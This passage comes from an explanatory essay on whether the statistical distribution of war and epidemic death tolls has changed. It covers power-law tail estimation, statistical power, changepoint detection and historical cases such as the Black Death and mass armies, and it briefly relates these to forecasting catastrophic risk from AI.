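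Without that part of the increase, less would offset the decline in Europe, and the world as a whole should show a decline, as Spagat and colleagues find with Project Mars. But if many of the additional nineteenth-century wars were colonial conquests, part of the global decline could come from the end of one kind of war rather than greater peace in general. Clauset told Nautilus that a model that included where wars were fought, who fought them and why might reveal a change sooner. Such a model would also be the natural way to test his regional explanation.

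If opposing trends did cancel out, it also matters whether they did so by coincidence. Clauset suggests that some forces for peace may produce their own opposition; for example, economic ties can reduce the risk of war but may also provoke a nationalist backlash that raises it. The University of Colorado Boulder (2018) quotes him as saying that individuals and coalitions shape particular wars, but that the international system seems to limit their effect on long-term patterns. If this kind of feedback kept the rate of war stable, it might continue to do so, whereas a chance balance between unrelated trends could end at any time.

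### What this implies for AI

Railways, machine guns, aircraft and nuclear weapons transformed how wars are fought, but the sizes of interstate wars still fit a single power law. This is a good reason to doubt that a major new technology must change the statistics of catastrophe. Anyone who argues that AI makes historical data irrelevant needs to explain why AI would have a visible effect on the distribution of death tolls when those technologies did not.

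The historical record does not show that every new technology leaves the risk of very large wars unchanged. Nuclear weapons made it possible for a war to kill far more people than the Second World War did, but no state has used one in war since 1945. If there had been a 1 percent chance each year from 1946 onward of a nuclear war larger than any war on record, the chance of reaching the end of 2003 without one would still have been about 56 percent. In that case, the statistics of the wars that did occur would not have shown that the tail had become much heavier.

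People may also have absorbed much of the change by adapting to it. If Spagat and colleagues are right about the Korean War, the superpowers became more cautious only after a war that came dangerously close to nuclear use, and they then had years to work out how to manage their rivalry. The statistics of war could stay stable under AI for the same reason, but only if the early disasters were small enough to survive and people had enough time to learn from them.

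## How much data it takes to detect a changed tail

Several of the tests on interstate wars found no change in the severity distribution. The strength of that evidence depends on each test's statistical power, the probability that it detects a change of a given size if the change is real. Power depends mainly on the number of large wars in the data, and there have been few.

### The precision of one exponent

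To estimate a tail exponent, an analyst divides each event's size by the threshold x_min and takes the natural logarithm:

y = ln(x / x_min)

If the sizes follow a power law with tail exponent a, these logarithms follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/a. For n events, the log-likelihood, which measures how well each possible value of a accounts for the data, is

ℓ(a) = n ln a − a Σy

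This function peaks at a = n / Σy, which is the usual estimate. A sharp peak means that the data fit only a narrow range of exponents, so Newman derives the error from the peak's width. The curvature at the peak is n/a², and the standard error is one divided by the square root of the curvature:

standard error ≈ a / √n

For Clauset's 51 large wars, this reproduces his stated error of 0.07 and gives a 95 percent range for the exponent of about 0.38 to 0.68. A large war's chance of reaching a thousand times the threshold is 7 percent at the lower end of that range and 0.9 percent at the upper end. So even if the underlying process hasn't changed, nearly two centuries of wars leave the probability of one that size uncertain by a factor of seven.

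*Parameter estimation for power-law distributions by maximum likelihood methods* (2007) notes that estimating a larger exponent with the same absolute error requires a larger sample. But the error as a proportion of the exponent is always about 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so ratios of exponents are easier to work with than differences.

The formula is less reliable for small samples, and small samples also overestimate the exponent on average. When the threshold is known, the average estimate is too high by a factor of n / (n − 1), which is 25 percent for five events. A short recent record therefore tends to make the tail look thinner than it is.

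### Comparing two periods

Suppose an analyst has n events from before a possible change and n from after it, and estimates an exponent for each period. The logarithm of the ratio between the two estimates has a standard error of √(2/n). A test at the 5 percent level reports a change when this logarithm is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to succeed 80 percent of the time, the true value must be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total. If r is the true ratio of the exponents, then

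ln r = 2.80 × √(2/n), so n ≈ 15.7 / (ln r)²

The table applies this formula to a fall in the exponent from 0.53, assuming large wars occur at Clauset's rate of 51 in 181 years. The last column shows how much the fall would raise the chance that a large war kills at least as many people as the Second World War, whose death toll was about 2,400 times the threshold for a large war.

| Ratio of exponents | New exponent | Events needed in each period | Years needed in each period | Increase in the chance of matching the Second World War |
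|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.48 | 1,730 | 6,100 | 1.5 times |
| 1.25 | 0.42 | 315 | 1,120 | 2.3 times |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 96 | 340 | 3.9 times |
| 2 | 0.27 | 33 | 116 | 7.8 times |
| 3 | 0.18 | 13 | 46 | 16 times |

A change that more than doubled the risk of another war on that scale could therefore take over a thousand years to detect. Halving the exponent would make such a war nearly eight times as likely, and even that change would take more than a century to detect.

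New data can only partly solve the problem, because the old record has a fixed size. With 51 wars in that record, even unlimited data from after the change would give an analyst less than 80 percent power to detect a ratio below about 1.5. The same limit applies to comparisons of AI disasters with those 51 wars.

Splitting the record since 1823 at 1940 also produces groups of unequal size. If the 51 wars had been spread evenly over time, about 33 would have begun before 1940 and 18 afterwards. A test comparing those two groups would detect a halved exponent about 66 percent of the time, but a ratio of 1.25 between the exponents only about 12 percent of the time. The two estimates would have to differ by a factor of at least 1.78 to be significant, so if the real ratio were 1.25, any significant result would exaggerate it.

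### How long the peace must last

Clauset used a simulation to estimate how much longer the long peace would have to last. He extended his simulated histories past 2003 by starting new wars at random at the historical rate. He then extended the real record at its postwar pace of one large war (at least 26,625 battle deaths) every 12.8 years. The peace would have lasted long enough once 95 percent of the simulated histories contained more large wars than the extended real record.

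The postwar peace would have to last about 100 more years to become statistically significant. Clauset's original 2018 article gives a range of at least 100 to 140 years. Even with no large wars anywhere after 2003, the peace would become significant only a few decades sooner.

His totals begin in 1823, so the many large wars of 1914 to 1939 partly offset the quiet that followed. Counting only from 1940 would shorten the wait to detect a change. At the long-run rate of 24 large wars in 181 years, the chance of ten or fewer in 128 years is about 5 percent. At the postwar pace, there would be ten between 1940 and 2068, which is about 65 years after his data end. But this calculation assumes that the long-run rate is known exactly, and it starts in 1940 because the years that followed were quiet.

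A few decades of relative peace are weak evidence that large wars have become less frequent. Five large wars in 64 years are about 2.2 times as probable if their rate had fallen to half the long-run average as if it had stayed the same. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of forecasting methods, therefore goes too far in arguing that armed conflicts are so far apart that such a period means nothing statistically.

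### Searching for an unknown date

The calculations above assume that the analyst already knows when any change happened. If the analyst has to search for the date, each date tested is another chance for a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5 percent level have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. *Forecasting* compares belief in the long peace to the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, named after a man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes that are closest together.

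A simple correction is to test each of ten dates at the 0.5 percent level. That raises the required number of events by about 70 percent, so detecting a halved exponent would take about 55 wars in each period instead of 33. The correction is stricter than necessary when the dates are close together, because the tests then share most of their data.

A recent change is especially hard to detect. If only five of the 51 wars came after it, the exponents before and after would have to differ by a factor of almost four for a test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. The approximation behind this figure is rough for so few events.

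Fagan and colleagues tested how well changepoint methods work on simulated power-law data before applying any to real wars. In their first simulations, they generated 1,000 records for each method. Each record had 600 events, with a tail exponent of 1.05 for the first 300 and 1.55 for the rest.

Most of the methods did not report the correct number of changes, which was one. Many reported more than ten, and would have reported even more if the software had not set a maximum. Methods that assumed a bell curve did particularly badly, because they can count a giant event as a change in the process even when the unchanged process would sometimes produce one.

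ED-PELT gave the best results. This algorithm compares the whole observed distribution before and after a date without assuming a formula for it. Options for its complexity penalty include CROPS, which tries a range of values, and mBIC, which applies a fixed rule.

| Method | Median error, in events | Share of reported changepoints within 8 events of the real one |
|---|---|---|
| ED-PELT with CROPS | 15 | 32% |
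| ED-PELT with mBIC | 44 | 18% |
| A method that allows at most one changepoint | 39 | 20% |
| The worst method, which assumed a bell curve | 294 | 1% |

The error here is the largest distance from any real or reported changepoint to the nearest one of the other kind, so false changepoints increase it. Even with the best method, about two-thirds of the reported changepoints were more than eight events, or roughly three years in the historical record, from the nearest real one.

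For two exponents that differ this much, the formula above requires only about 104 events on each side of a known date, and the simulated records had 300. An analyst can therefore have more than enough data to establish that the tail changed but still be unable to identify the year.

Fagan and colleagues then varied the size of the change and the length of the record, with 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 events on each side of the change. They set the tail exponent up to 0.5 above a central value of 0.7 or 1.3 on one side, and the same amount below it on the other. ED-PELT improved with longer records under both penalties. With the other penalties, longer records made the results worse by increasing the number of reported changepoints.

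CROPS usually did better than mBIC, but it detected many false changepoints when the two exponents were equal or almost equal. It could also miss real ones. In one record of 575 events with four changes, it found only the most drastic. Fagan and colleagues used both penalties on the war data because of these opposite weaknesses.

They also conclude that mBIC rarely misses a change, so if it reports none, we can be confident there was none. That is reasonable for large changes but not for small ones. One of their smallest changes was between tail exponents of 0.65 and 0.75, a difference that doubles the chance of an event a thousand times the threshold. With 100 events on each side, even a test that uses the known date of the change would detect it only about 17 percent of the time.

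False changepoints also occur with distributions other than power laws and in larger samples. Jacobs and Chen simulated week-long records of people's movement, each with several thousand readings and 13 changes between sleep and waking. Although they gave a standard algorithm the correct type of distribution, it reported an average of 2.5 to 3.4 changepoints per record that were nowhere near a real change.

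Supplying approximate times for the changes almost eliminated these errors, even when the times were off by one or two hours. But when the changes were faint, wrong times caused the algorithm to miss an average of 1.2 real changes per record instead of 0.5.

### When a test finds no change

A test with little power will usually find no change whether or not there was one, so its result is weak evidence either way. Clauset acknowledges that his modest sample lowers the power of any test, and that efforts to prevent large wars have not yet changed the statistics enough for anyone to tell whether those efforts are working.

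This caution is easy to overlook. *A statistical look at the probability of future major wars* (Yirka, 2018) reported that Clauset had concluded there is nothing special about the current peace. Clauset himself writes in one passage that the probability of a large war appears to have remained constant, which is more than his tests can establish.

An equivalence test is a better way to argue for continuity. The analyst chooses the smallest change that would matter, such as a ratio of 1.25 between the exponents. The null hypothesis is that the exponent changed by at least that much in either direction. The analyst can claim equivalence at the 5 percent level only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio lies between 1/1.25 and 1.25. A small sample widens the interval, which makes continuity harder to establish.

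If both groups in the even split of 33 and 18 wars gave exactly the same exponent, the interval for the ratio would still run from 0.62 to 1.62. The analyst could rule out a halving or doubling of the exponent but not a change by a factor of 1.5. For an 80 percent chance of showing that two equal exponents are within a factor of 1.25 of each other, each period would need about 344 wars, or 1,200 years of data.

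A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. In the same example, the matching estimates would give a Bayes factor of about 16 in favour of no change over a halved exponent, but only about 1.3 in favour of no change over a ratio of 1.25. Someone who had considered no change and a halving equally likely would end up 94 percent confident in no change. Someone who had considered no change and a ratio of 1.25 equally likely would end up 57 percent confident.

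The Bayes factor depends on the alternative, which the analyst has to specify. If the alternative covers ratios typically within a factor of two of no change, the Bayes factor in favour of no change is about 2.6. If the range typically extends to a factor of ten, the Bayes factor rises to about 8, because the wider alternative gives much of its probability to changes that the data rule out. Reporting the result for several specific ratios avoids this problem and lets a forecaster see which changes remain possible.

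### Uncertain thresholds and death tolls

The sample-size formula assumes that the analyst knows the threshold above which the power law holds. The war record has 51 events above its threshold. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 to locate the threshold well, although they had deliberately made their test case difficult.

Setting the threshold too low biases the estimated exponent by including events that don't follow the power law, while setting it too high discards valid data. Choosing a separate threshold for each period can make two identical distributions appear to differ, because each estimate then describes a different part of the same curve.

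Clauset and colleagues recommend a bootstrap to measure the uncertainty in the threshold and the exponent. The analyst randomly draws a sample of the same size from the recorded events, allowing repeats, and estimates both values from it. After about 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the estimates shows how uncertain they are.

An error in one war's death toll has little effect on the estimated exponent, because the estimate uses logarithms. Fagan and colleagues cite an estimate of 5 million military deaths in the Taiping rebellion, about 45 times the battle deaths listed in the Correlates of War data. If the toll for one of Clauset's 51 wars were too low by that factor, correcting it would lower the exponent from 0.53 to 0.51. In a group of 18 wars, the same correction would lower it to 0.48.

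An error that affects every war in a period is more serious, and collecting more wars does not reduce it. If records understated every toll by half, the exponent would stay the same, but about 31 percent of the wars above the threshold would drop out of the sample and the arrival rate would seem to have fallen. If the error grows with the size of the war, the estimated exponent changes too. For example, if chroniclers exaggerated by an additional 78 percent for every tenfold increase in deaths, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 1.25. A later improvement in record-keeping would then look as if the tail had thinned.

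### What smaller events can reveal

The math for detecting a change in frequency is similar. If events arrive independently, the logarithm of the ratio between the event counts in two periods, N₁ and N₂, has a standard error of √(1/N₁ + 1/N₂). Detecting a doubled rate with 80 percent power takes about 25 events in the first period and 49 in an equally long second one. The advantage of testing frequency is that analysts can count events of every size, including those too small to follow the power law.

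For wars above Clauset's threshold, each period would have to last about 87 years. Using all 95 interstate wars reduces this to 47 years. Civil wars are much more common. The catalogue Clauset and colleagues used to study escalation lists 264 between 1946 and 2008, and at that rate each period would need to last only six years. These figures are too low if wars cluster, because related wars provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

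Smaller events can also improve the estimate of an exponent. If all the civil wars followed a single power law, analysts could detect a halved exponent with about eight years of data on each side of the change, compared with 116 years for large interstate wars.

But most of those data would come from outside the tail of the distribution. The median civil war in that catalogue killed 684 people in battle, a tenth of Clauset's threshold for interstate wars, and the Second World War killed about 24,000 times as many. Partly for this reason, Clauset left civil wars out of his sample.

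Cunen and Hjort (2020), in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*, show how one kind of data can support another. They analyse each source separately, convert the results into log-likelihoods and add them. In one example, on drugs that reduce bleeding after childbirth, six trials reported average blood loss, while five reported only how many women lost more than 500 millilitres.

The five trials could not give an estimate in millilitres by themselves, because they showed only the drug's effect relative to the natural variation between patients. The other six supplied that variation, and the combined estimate was more precise than any single trial's. This relies on the assumption that the effect and the variation are the same in all eleven trials.

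Drawing conclusions about catastrophes from small events similarly requires assuming that the two share some quantity. If small events have doubled in frequency, we can infer that large ones have too only by assuming that the same fraction of small events still become large. Clauset observed that military disputes seem to be increasing without a detectable increase in large wars, so this assumption may not hold.

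Inferring the tail exponent from small events requires the stronger assumption that the balance between growth and stopping is the same at every size. Suppose emergency services still contain disasters of up to 100,000 deaths as well as ever but can no longer contain larger ones. Even a million records of disasters below that size would show no change.

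## New causes of mass death in the past

Some of the deadliest events in history followed a change in what could kill people on a large scale. A disease reached people who had never been exposed to it, or a government gained the power to raise a mass army or take a whole country's grain. A forecaster working just before such an event would have had only the earlier record, so we can compare that record with what happened next.

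| Event | Deaths | Share of the affected population | Share of the world | Worst comparable event before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death in Europe, 1347–1351 | about 24–40 million | 30–50% of Europe | 6–10% | The plague pandemic that began in 541, toll disputed |
| Epidemics in the Americas, 1492–1600 | 39–72 million | about 90% of the Americas | about 10% | None known across a whole continent |
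| French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars, 1792–1815 | 2.5 million in battle | a little over 1% of Europe | about 0.25% | Thirty Years' War, 2.1 million in battle |
| China's famine, 1958–1962 | about 15–45 million | 2–7% of China | 0.5–1.5% | China's famine of 1876–1879, about 9–13 million |

### Plague, smallpox and famine

The Black Death was an epidemic of plague, a bacterial disease that spread along trade routes and reached the ports of the Mediterranean by ship in 1347. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) lists it with other epidemics among people who had little or no immunity. One killed about 25 percent of the people of Athens in 430 BC, and smallpox killed about 30 percent of the people of Japan in 735. The Black Death killed a somewhat larger share, 30 to 50 percent. A forecaster who knew of the earlier epidemics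 would have been less surprised by that share than by losses on this scale across most of a continent within five years.

The bacterium that caused the Black Death had already caused a pandemic that began in 541 and returned in waves for about two centuries. A record that covered only the five centuries before 1347 would have left out that earlier pandemic.

Koch and colleagues collected 119 published estimates of the 1492 population of seven regions of the Americas. They added up every possible combination of regional figures. The median total was 60.5 million people, and half of the totals fell between 44.8 and 78.2 million. Earlier scholars had proposed totals from below 10 million to 112 million, and about 40 million was often quoted. For 1600, they used the median of five other studies, 6 million, which implies a fall of 54.5 million, or 90 percent. That loss was 10 percent of the world's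 population, according to The Conversation's *European colonisation of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population* (2019).

Koch and colleagues estimate the loss at 87 to 92 percent, but this range is too narrow because it allows only for uncertainty about the population in 1492. Published estimates of the number of survivors range from 4.5 to 14.4 million, and using the highest would reduce the loss to 76 percent. The 54.5 million is the fall in population over a century, not a count of deaths from disease. Nearly everyone alive in 1492 would have died by 1600 anyway, and the fall includes births that never happened, so it can't be compared directly with the death toll of a five-year epidemic.

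The loss was so large mainly because one epidemic followed another. Koch and colleagues count at least eight major diseases that arrived from overseas, and note that a new disease often killed about 30 percent of people without immunity. If each of the eight killed 30 percent of those still alive, the share left at the end would be

0.7^8 ≈ 0.06

which is a loss of about 94 percent. Real epidemics varied much more. Smallpox killed 30 to 50 percent of the people of Mexico in 1520, and a disease known as cocoliztli killed about 80 percent between 1545 and 1548. War, slavery and hunger added to the deaths. Still, the arithmetic shows where a forecast from older epidemics would have failed. It could have been roughly right about one epidemic and badly wrong about the total, because no population in the older record had met so many new diseases in a row.

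The famine during China's Great Leap Forward came more from government policy than from the weather. Officials merged farms into communes, moved farm workers into steelmaking and construction, and took grain based on greatly inflated harvest reports. A common middle estimate is 30 million deaths, nearly three times the toll of China's famine of 1876 to 1879. The gap is smaller relative to population, because the earlier famine killed between 2 and 4 percent of the Chinese.

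A forecaster in 1957 who studied only droughts and floods in China would have missed the danger of collectivising farms and seizing grain. The Soviet government had done both in the early 1930s, and the famine that followed killed roughly 5 to 9 million people, or 3 to 6 percent of the Soviet population. As with plague, there was a precedent, but a forecaster could easily have left out the part of the record that contained it.

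### Mass armies after the French Revolution

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought against Napoleon, thought the French Revolution had transformed war by making it the business of a whole people. Cederman, Warren and Sornette (2011), in *Testing Clausewitz*, looked for this change in the sizes of wars. They argue that nationalism let governments raise far larger armies, because citizens who identified with a nation were more willing to fight for it.

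One study fitted a power law to wars with at least 10,000 battle deaths, taken from a list of 118 wars between 1495 and 1997 that involved at least one major power. The tail exponent was 0.65 ± 0.1 for wars before 1789 and 0.35 ± 0.07 for later ones. The older exponent implies that about 5 percent of these wars would reach a million battle deaths, and the newer one implies 20 percent.

Cederman and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0045 for the difference between the exponents. Recalculating it from their list with a test that allows a change in either direction gives about 0.015, which is still fairly strong evidence. Their comparison that does not assume a power law gives 0.022. Clauset found no detectable change, but his data begin in 1823, so his result does not contradict theirs.

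The list also shows what kind of change it was.

| Battle deaths | Wars that began 1495–1788 | Wars that began 1789–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 43 | 9 |
| 100,000 to 999,999 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 million or more | 2 | 5 |

Wars with at least a million battle deaths became about 3.5 times as frequent per century, although that rests on only seven wars. Wars in the smallest category became less than a third as frequent. Both changes lowered the exponent, so only part of its fall reflects an increase in very large wars. A forecaster also needs the arrival rate, which fell too and partly offset the heavier tail.

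In 1788, the older record's exponent of 0.65 would have implied about an 11 percent chance that at least one of the next 19 wars above the threshold would be as large as the Second World War. The later exponent of 0.35 implies about a 71 percent chance. If the later exponent is right, someone relying on the older record would have greatly underestimated the chance of such a war.

More data would not have corrected the error in time. Only 11 wars passed the threshold between 1789 and 1913, and they give an exponent of 0.44. A difference that large from the earlier 0.65 would arise by chance about one time in five. The statistical case for a change after the French Revolution depends on the two World Wars, which began more than a century later.

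The date of the change is less certain than Cederman and colleagues suggest. They compared the wars in the 75 years before each possible date with those in the 75 years after it, and found a difference significant at the 5 percent level only for dates between 1780 and 1790. But on their list, 9 of the 15 wars that began between 1785 and 1859 killed fewer than 10,000 people in battle, compared with none of the 11 in the previous 75 years. This increase in the share of smaller wars is the largest difference between the two groups. The wars with at least 10,000 battle deaths, 11 in the earlier period and 6 in the later one, are too few to show a significant difference. The search for a date may therefore have detected a run of small wars in the early nineteenth century.

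Cederman and colleagues also tried to rule out other explanations. They divided each toll by world population, and then by world economic output per person as a stand-in for technology, and the results stayed the same. However, multiplying or dividing every toll in a period by a similar factor barely changes the tail exponent. General population growth is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a technology that made large wars deadlier without making small ones deadlier could still be one.

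Their own explanation is a feedback between enemies, in which each state's mobilisation makes it easier for the other to recruit. In their model, the number of soldiers S₁ in one state grows at the rate

dS₁/dt = g (S₁/N₁)^b (S₂/N₂)^c

where N₁ and N₂ are the two populations, S₂ is the number of enemy soldiers and g is a constant. The powers b and c describe how growth depends on the soldiers already raised at home and by the enemy. The second state follows the same kind of equation. If b + c is greater than 1, both armies grow faster and faster. Suppose that fighting is equally likely to start at any moment during this build-up and that deaths are proportional to the number of soldiers. The tail exponent is then

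a = b + c − 1

The fall from 0.65 to 0.35 means that b + c fell from 1.65 to 1.35. For the same g, the lower power makes the armies grow faster, because S/N is less than 1 and raising such a fraction to a lower power gives a larger number. With 1 percent of each population under arms, the armies grow about four times as fast after the change.

The model gives a reason why the exponent would change, which most studies of war sizes lack. Testing it directly would require knowing the order in which states mobilised, but the data give only yearly totals from 1816 onward. Cederman later worked on Clauset and colleagues' study of escalation, published in *Science Advances* in August 2026, but its yearly death tolls begin in 1946, so they cannot show whether wars escalated differently before 1789.

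### Nuclear weapons

The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 killed between 100,000 and 200,000 people by the end of that year. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb more than 3,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and by the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads. Although this was one of the largest and best-documented changes in the means of killing, no nuclear attack has killed anyone since 1945.

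The absence of nuclear war since 1945 could mean that deterrence works, that governments have been careful, or that they have been lucky. Each explanation implies a different risk for the next century, so a forecaster would need evidence other than death tolls, such as the history of false alarms and crises.

### What a new record can tell us

It is tempting to treat an unprecedented disaster as proof of a new process. But even a process that never changes will produce new records. In a series of k independent events from one distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the latest one is a record is

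P(the k-th event is a record) = 1/k

Krug's *Records in a changing world* explains that this is true whatever the shape of the distribution. The expected number of records in n events, counting the first, is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or about ln n + 0.58. A stationary list of 118 wars should therefore contain about five records. *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) notes that records in such a series occur independently of each other, so one record does not make the next more or less likely.

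The size of a new record is also weak evidence when the tail is heavy. Under a power law with tail exponent a, an event that exceeds the old record has probability c^−a of being at least c times as large as that record, whatever its size. *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* (Alcalde, Gouet and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to estimate tail exponents, since the ratios between successive records follow a power law with the same exponent as the events. With an exponent of 0.53, half of all new records are at least 3.7 times as large as the old one, and about 30 percent are at least ten times as large.

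Suppose a forecaster is unsure whether the exponent is still 0.53 or has fallen to 0.35, which would mean a heavier tail. The chance that a new record is at least ten times the old one is 30 percent in the first case and 45 percent in the second. Seeing such a record should raise the forecaster's odds of the heavier tail by a factor of only 1.5.

A single jump in the record for battle deaths can be a misleading sign that warfare has changed. In the list of wars compiled by Cederman and colleagues, the largest jump came with the Thirty Years' War, which began in 1618 and killed 21 times as many people in battle as the deadliest earlier war. A jump that large has about a 14 percent chance under the exponent for that period. The wars that began in 1792 exceeded that toll by only 22 percent. Judging by the size of the jump would therefore date the great change in warfare to 1618, almost two centuries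 before the French Revolution.

Several records close together are more informative than one. Three of the 39 wars since 1789 set a new record. In a stationary list of 118 wars, the chance of at least three records among the last 39 is below 1 percent. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the first of the three wars began only three years after 1789, and historians chose that date partly because of the wars that followed.

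A shortage of record-breaking events wouldn't show that the process is stable either. Krug calculates how often records occur when the typical size of an event keeps growing. If typical size grows in proportion to the number of events so far, and the tail exponent is 0.53, the chance of a record at the n-th event approaches 1.53/n, compared with 1/n in a stationary series. The hundredth event would then be drawn from a distribution a hundred times as wide as the first event's, but records would occur only about one and a half times as often as in a stationary series.

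Records can also become more frequent because there are more events, even if the distribution of their severity stays the same. Krug shows that the chance of a record in the latest period then equals that period's share of all events so far. If the number of events doubles every decade, the latest decade always contains about half of them and has about a 50 percent chance of containing the record.

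### Better evidence of a new process

An explanation is more convincing if someone proposed it before the deaths it is supposed to explain. Clausewitz, who died in 1831, had already seen the Napoleonic Wars, but he also warned that the old limits on war would be hard to restore once they had fallen. The World Wars support this prediction about later wars, although he gave no dates or numbers and a vague warning is easy to confirm.

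A lasting change is also harder to attribute to chance than one extreme event. In the Americas, deaths remained very high whenever a new disease arrived. Koch and colleagues cite a malaria epidemic that killed 87 percent of the indigenous people it reached in the north-western United States between 1830 and 1840. China, by contrast, has had no famine on the scale of 1958 to 1962 since the government abandoned the policies behind it. Those policies were still a real cause, so a forecaster who refitted the tail to include the famine would have had to ask whether the same policies could return.

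The most persuasive evidence of a new cause is a rise in deaths only among people exposed to it, and only after their exposure begins. The Americas come closest to this pattern. The first recorded outbreak was on Hispaniola in 1497. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and the Inca Empire in the late 1520s, several years before the Spanish conquest of 1533. Archaeologists found that one province in what is now the south-western United States lost 87 percent of its population in the century after contact in 1541. Europe suffered no comparable collapse, even though ships crossed in both directions. A worldwide cause, such as a change in climate, would not readily explain why deaths rose after contact, at different times in different places.

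The evidence on mass armies does not show this pattern. Cederman and colleagues compared wars fought in Europe, Asia and the Middle East since 1816 and found no detectable difference between the regions' tail exponents. They take this as a sign that nationalism changed warfare everywhere. But they also say that nationalism reached some countries much later than others, so if it were responsible, one might expect the exponents to differ, at least in the nineteenth century. A sharper test would compare wars between states that had adopted mass conscription with wars between states that had not, though there may be too few large wars for a clear result.

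### The changes nobody remembers as disasters

The four catastrophes in the table were chosen because they were deadly. They show that a new cause can kill on a scale that the earlier record made seem unlikely, but they don't show how often this happens.

A simple calculation shows how this kind of selection can mislead. Suppose there are 50 types of disaster, each with 20 past events and a tail exponent of 0.53. A new technology then appears in each field but has no effect, and five more events follow. In about ten of the 50 fields, one of the five will set a new record, since the chance is 5 in 25. In about three, it will be at least ten times as large as any of the first 20 events. A historian who wrote only about those three fields would seem to have strong examples of technology changing the tail, even though none of the technologies had any effect.

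Many real changes had no visible effect on mass mortality, or reduced it. The telephone and photography changed daily life but caused no recognisable kind of mass death. Civil aviation created a new kind of accident, but the worst collision between airliners, at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. Vaccination eventually eradicated smallpox, one of the diseases that had devastated the Americas, and water treatment removed much of the danger from cholera and typhoid.

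Early warnings can also be wrong, or can prevent what they predict. In 1974, biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, partly because they feared creating new diseases. The following year, they agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar, California. No known epidemic has resulted from the technique, but we can't tell from this alone whether the danger was small or the precautions worked.

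A researcher estimating how often new mechanisms change the tail of the death-toll distribution would have to choose the mechanisms without looking at the deaths that followed. The researcher could take every major change in weapons, transport, medicine, farming and government named in histories written within a decade of its arrival. Each change would need a forecast based only on earlier data, and every case would need the same definition of a death and the same number of years of follow-up. Changes that led to no disaster and changes that saved lives would count as much as the others. The researcher would also have to decide beforehand how to treat changes that both cause and prevent deaths, as travel and medicine might in a modern pandemic.

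Even a carefully built sample would leave wide uncertainty about how often such changes make the tail heavier. If 3 out of 30 had done so, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 2 to 27 percent. That share would also be an average over very different mechanisms, so a forecaster would still need reasons to think that a particular new one was more or less dangerous than most.

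## Whether medicine and travel have changed the severity of pandemics

Most of the factors that determine how many people an epidemic kills have changed since the influenza pandemic of 1918. Doctors now have antibiotics and intensive care, most large cities have clean water, and an infected passenger can reach another continent in a day. It is mostly clear which of these changes reduce deaths and which increase them, but researchers disagree about whether pandemics have become more or less dangerous overall.

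### The parts of a pandemic death toll

Deaths from pandemics depend on how often new pathogens start to infect people, how fast they spread, what share of the infected die and how soon a response slows the spread.

| Part | Changes that increase deaths | Changes that reduce deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Deforestation, intensive livestock farming, laboratory accidents | Animal vaccination, laboratory safety rules |
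| Spread | Air travel, crowded cities | Clean water, sewers, vaccination |
| Deaths among the infected | Older populations, drug-resistant bacteria | Antibiotics, oxygen, intensive care |
| Response | War, distrust of governments | Disease surveillance, genetic sequencing, faster vaccine development |

The 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory illness, shows how quickly air travel can spread a disease. One person in a Hong Kong hotel infected ten others, six of whom then took international flights. Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto had outbreaks within days of the first reported case in Hong Kong.

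Some changes reduce the risk from pandemics in one way and increase it in another. Laboratories develop vaccines but can also release a pathogen by accident. Many virologists suspect that an influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because it closely resembled strains from the 1950s. Urban growth puts more people within reach of hospitals, but *Targeting Zoonotic Spillover Drivers for Global Pandemic Prevention* (2026) lists it among the factors that help an animal virus cause an epidemic in people.

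A medical success can leave people more exposed to other diseases. Smallpox vaccination also protects against mpox, a related disease, but countries stopped routine vaccination once smallpox was gone. *Associations between the 2022 global mpox outbreak and multifaceted factors* (2025) estimates that the chance of an mpox outbreak in the United States rose from 0.03 percent in 2012 to 27 percent in 2022. The calculation holds the virus constant and focuses on changes in human behaviour. The estimate for 2022 ranges from 4 to 95 percent, so the increase is much more credible than its exact size.

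If better treatment halved every death toll, the tail exponent of the severity distribution would stay the same, so a test that compared only exponents would not detect the change. Changes in how diseases spread and how societies respond can alter the exponent.

### Fitting a tail to past epidemics

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb applied the method they had used for wars to 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people. Their list runs from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The mean death toll is 4.9 million, but the median is only 76,000.

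A tail fitted to the 25 or so epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths has a shape parameter of 1.62, which is a tail exponent of 0.62. This implies that an epidemic whose death toll passes a very high threshold has about a 24 percent chance of reaching ten times that threshold. But the standard error of the shape parameter is 0.52, so the 95 percent range for that chance is about 2 to 42 percent. An estimate this imprecise could miss even a large effect of medicine.

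Cirillo and Taleb pooled ancient plagues with modern epidemics and did not look for a change in severity between them. They left the causes of the heavy tail in death tolls to other research. To allow for population growth, they repeated the analysis with death tolls rescaled to today's population and reached the same conclusions.

Their list also allows a crude check of whether large epidemics have become rarer. Three epidemics that began between 1600 and 1899 each killed at least 0.1 percent of the world's population. So did two that began after 1900, the 1918 influenza and HIV/AIDS, and COVID-19 has since become a third. The counts show no obvious decline, but they are far too small to establish a trend, and older records are less complete.

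Because the data end in April 2020, COVID-19 appears in the list with only 133,500 deaths, which is below the threshold for the tail. With the 14.8 million excess deaths that the World Health Organization estimates for 2020 and 2021, it would rank sixth.

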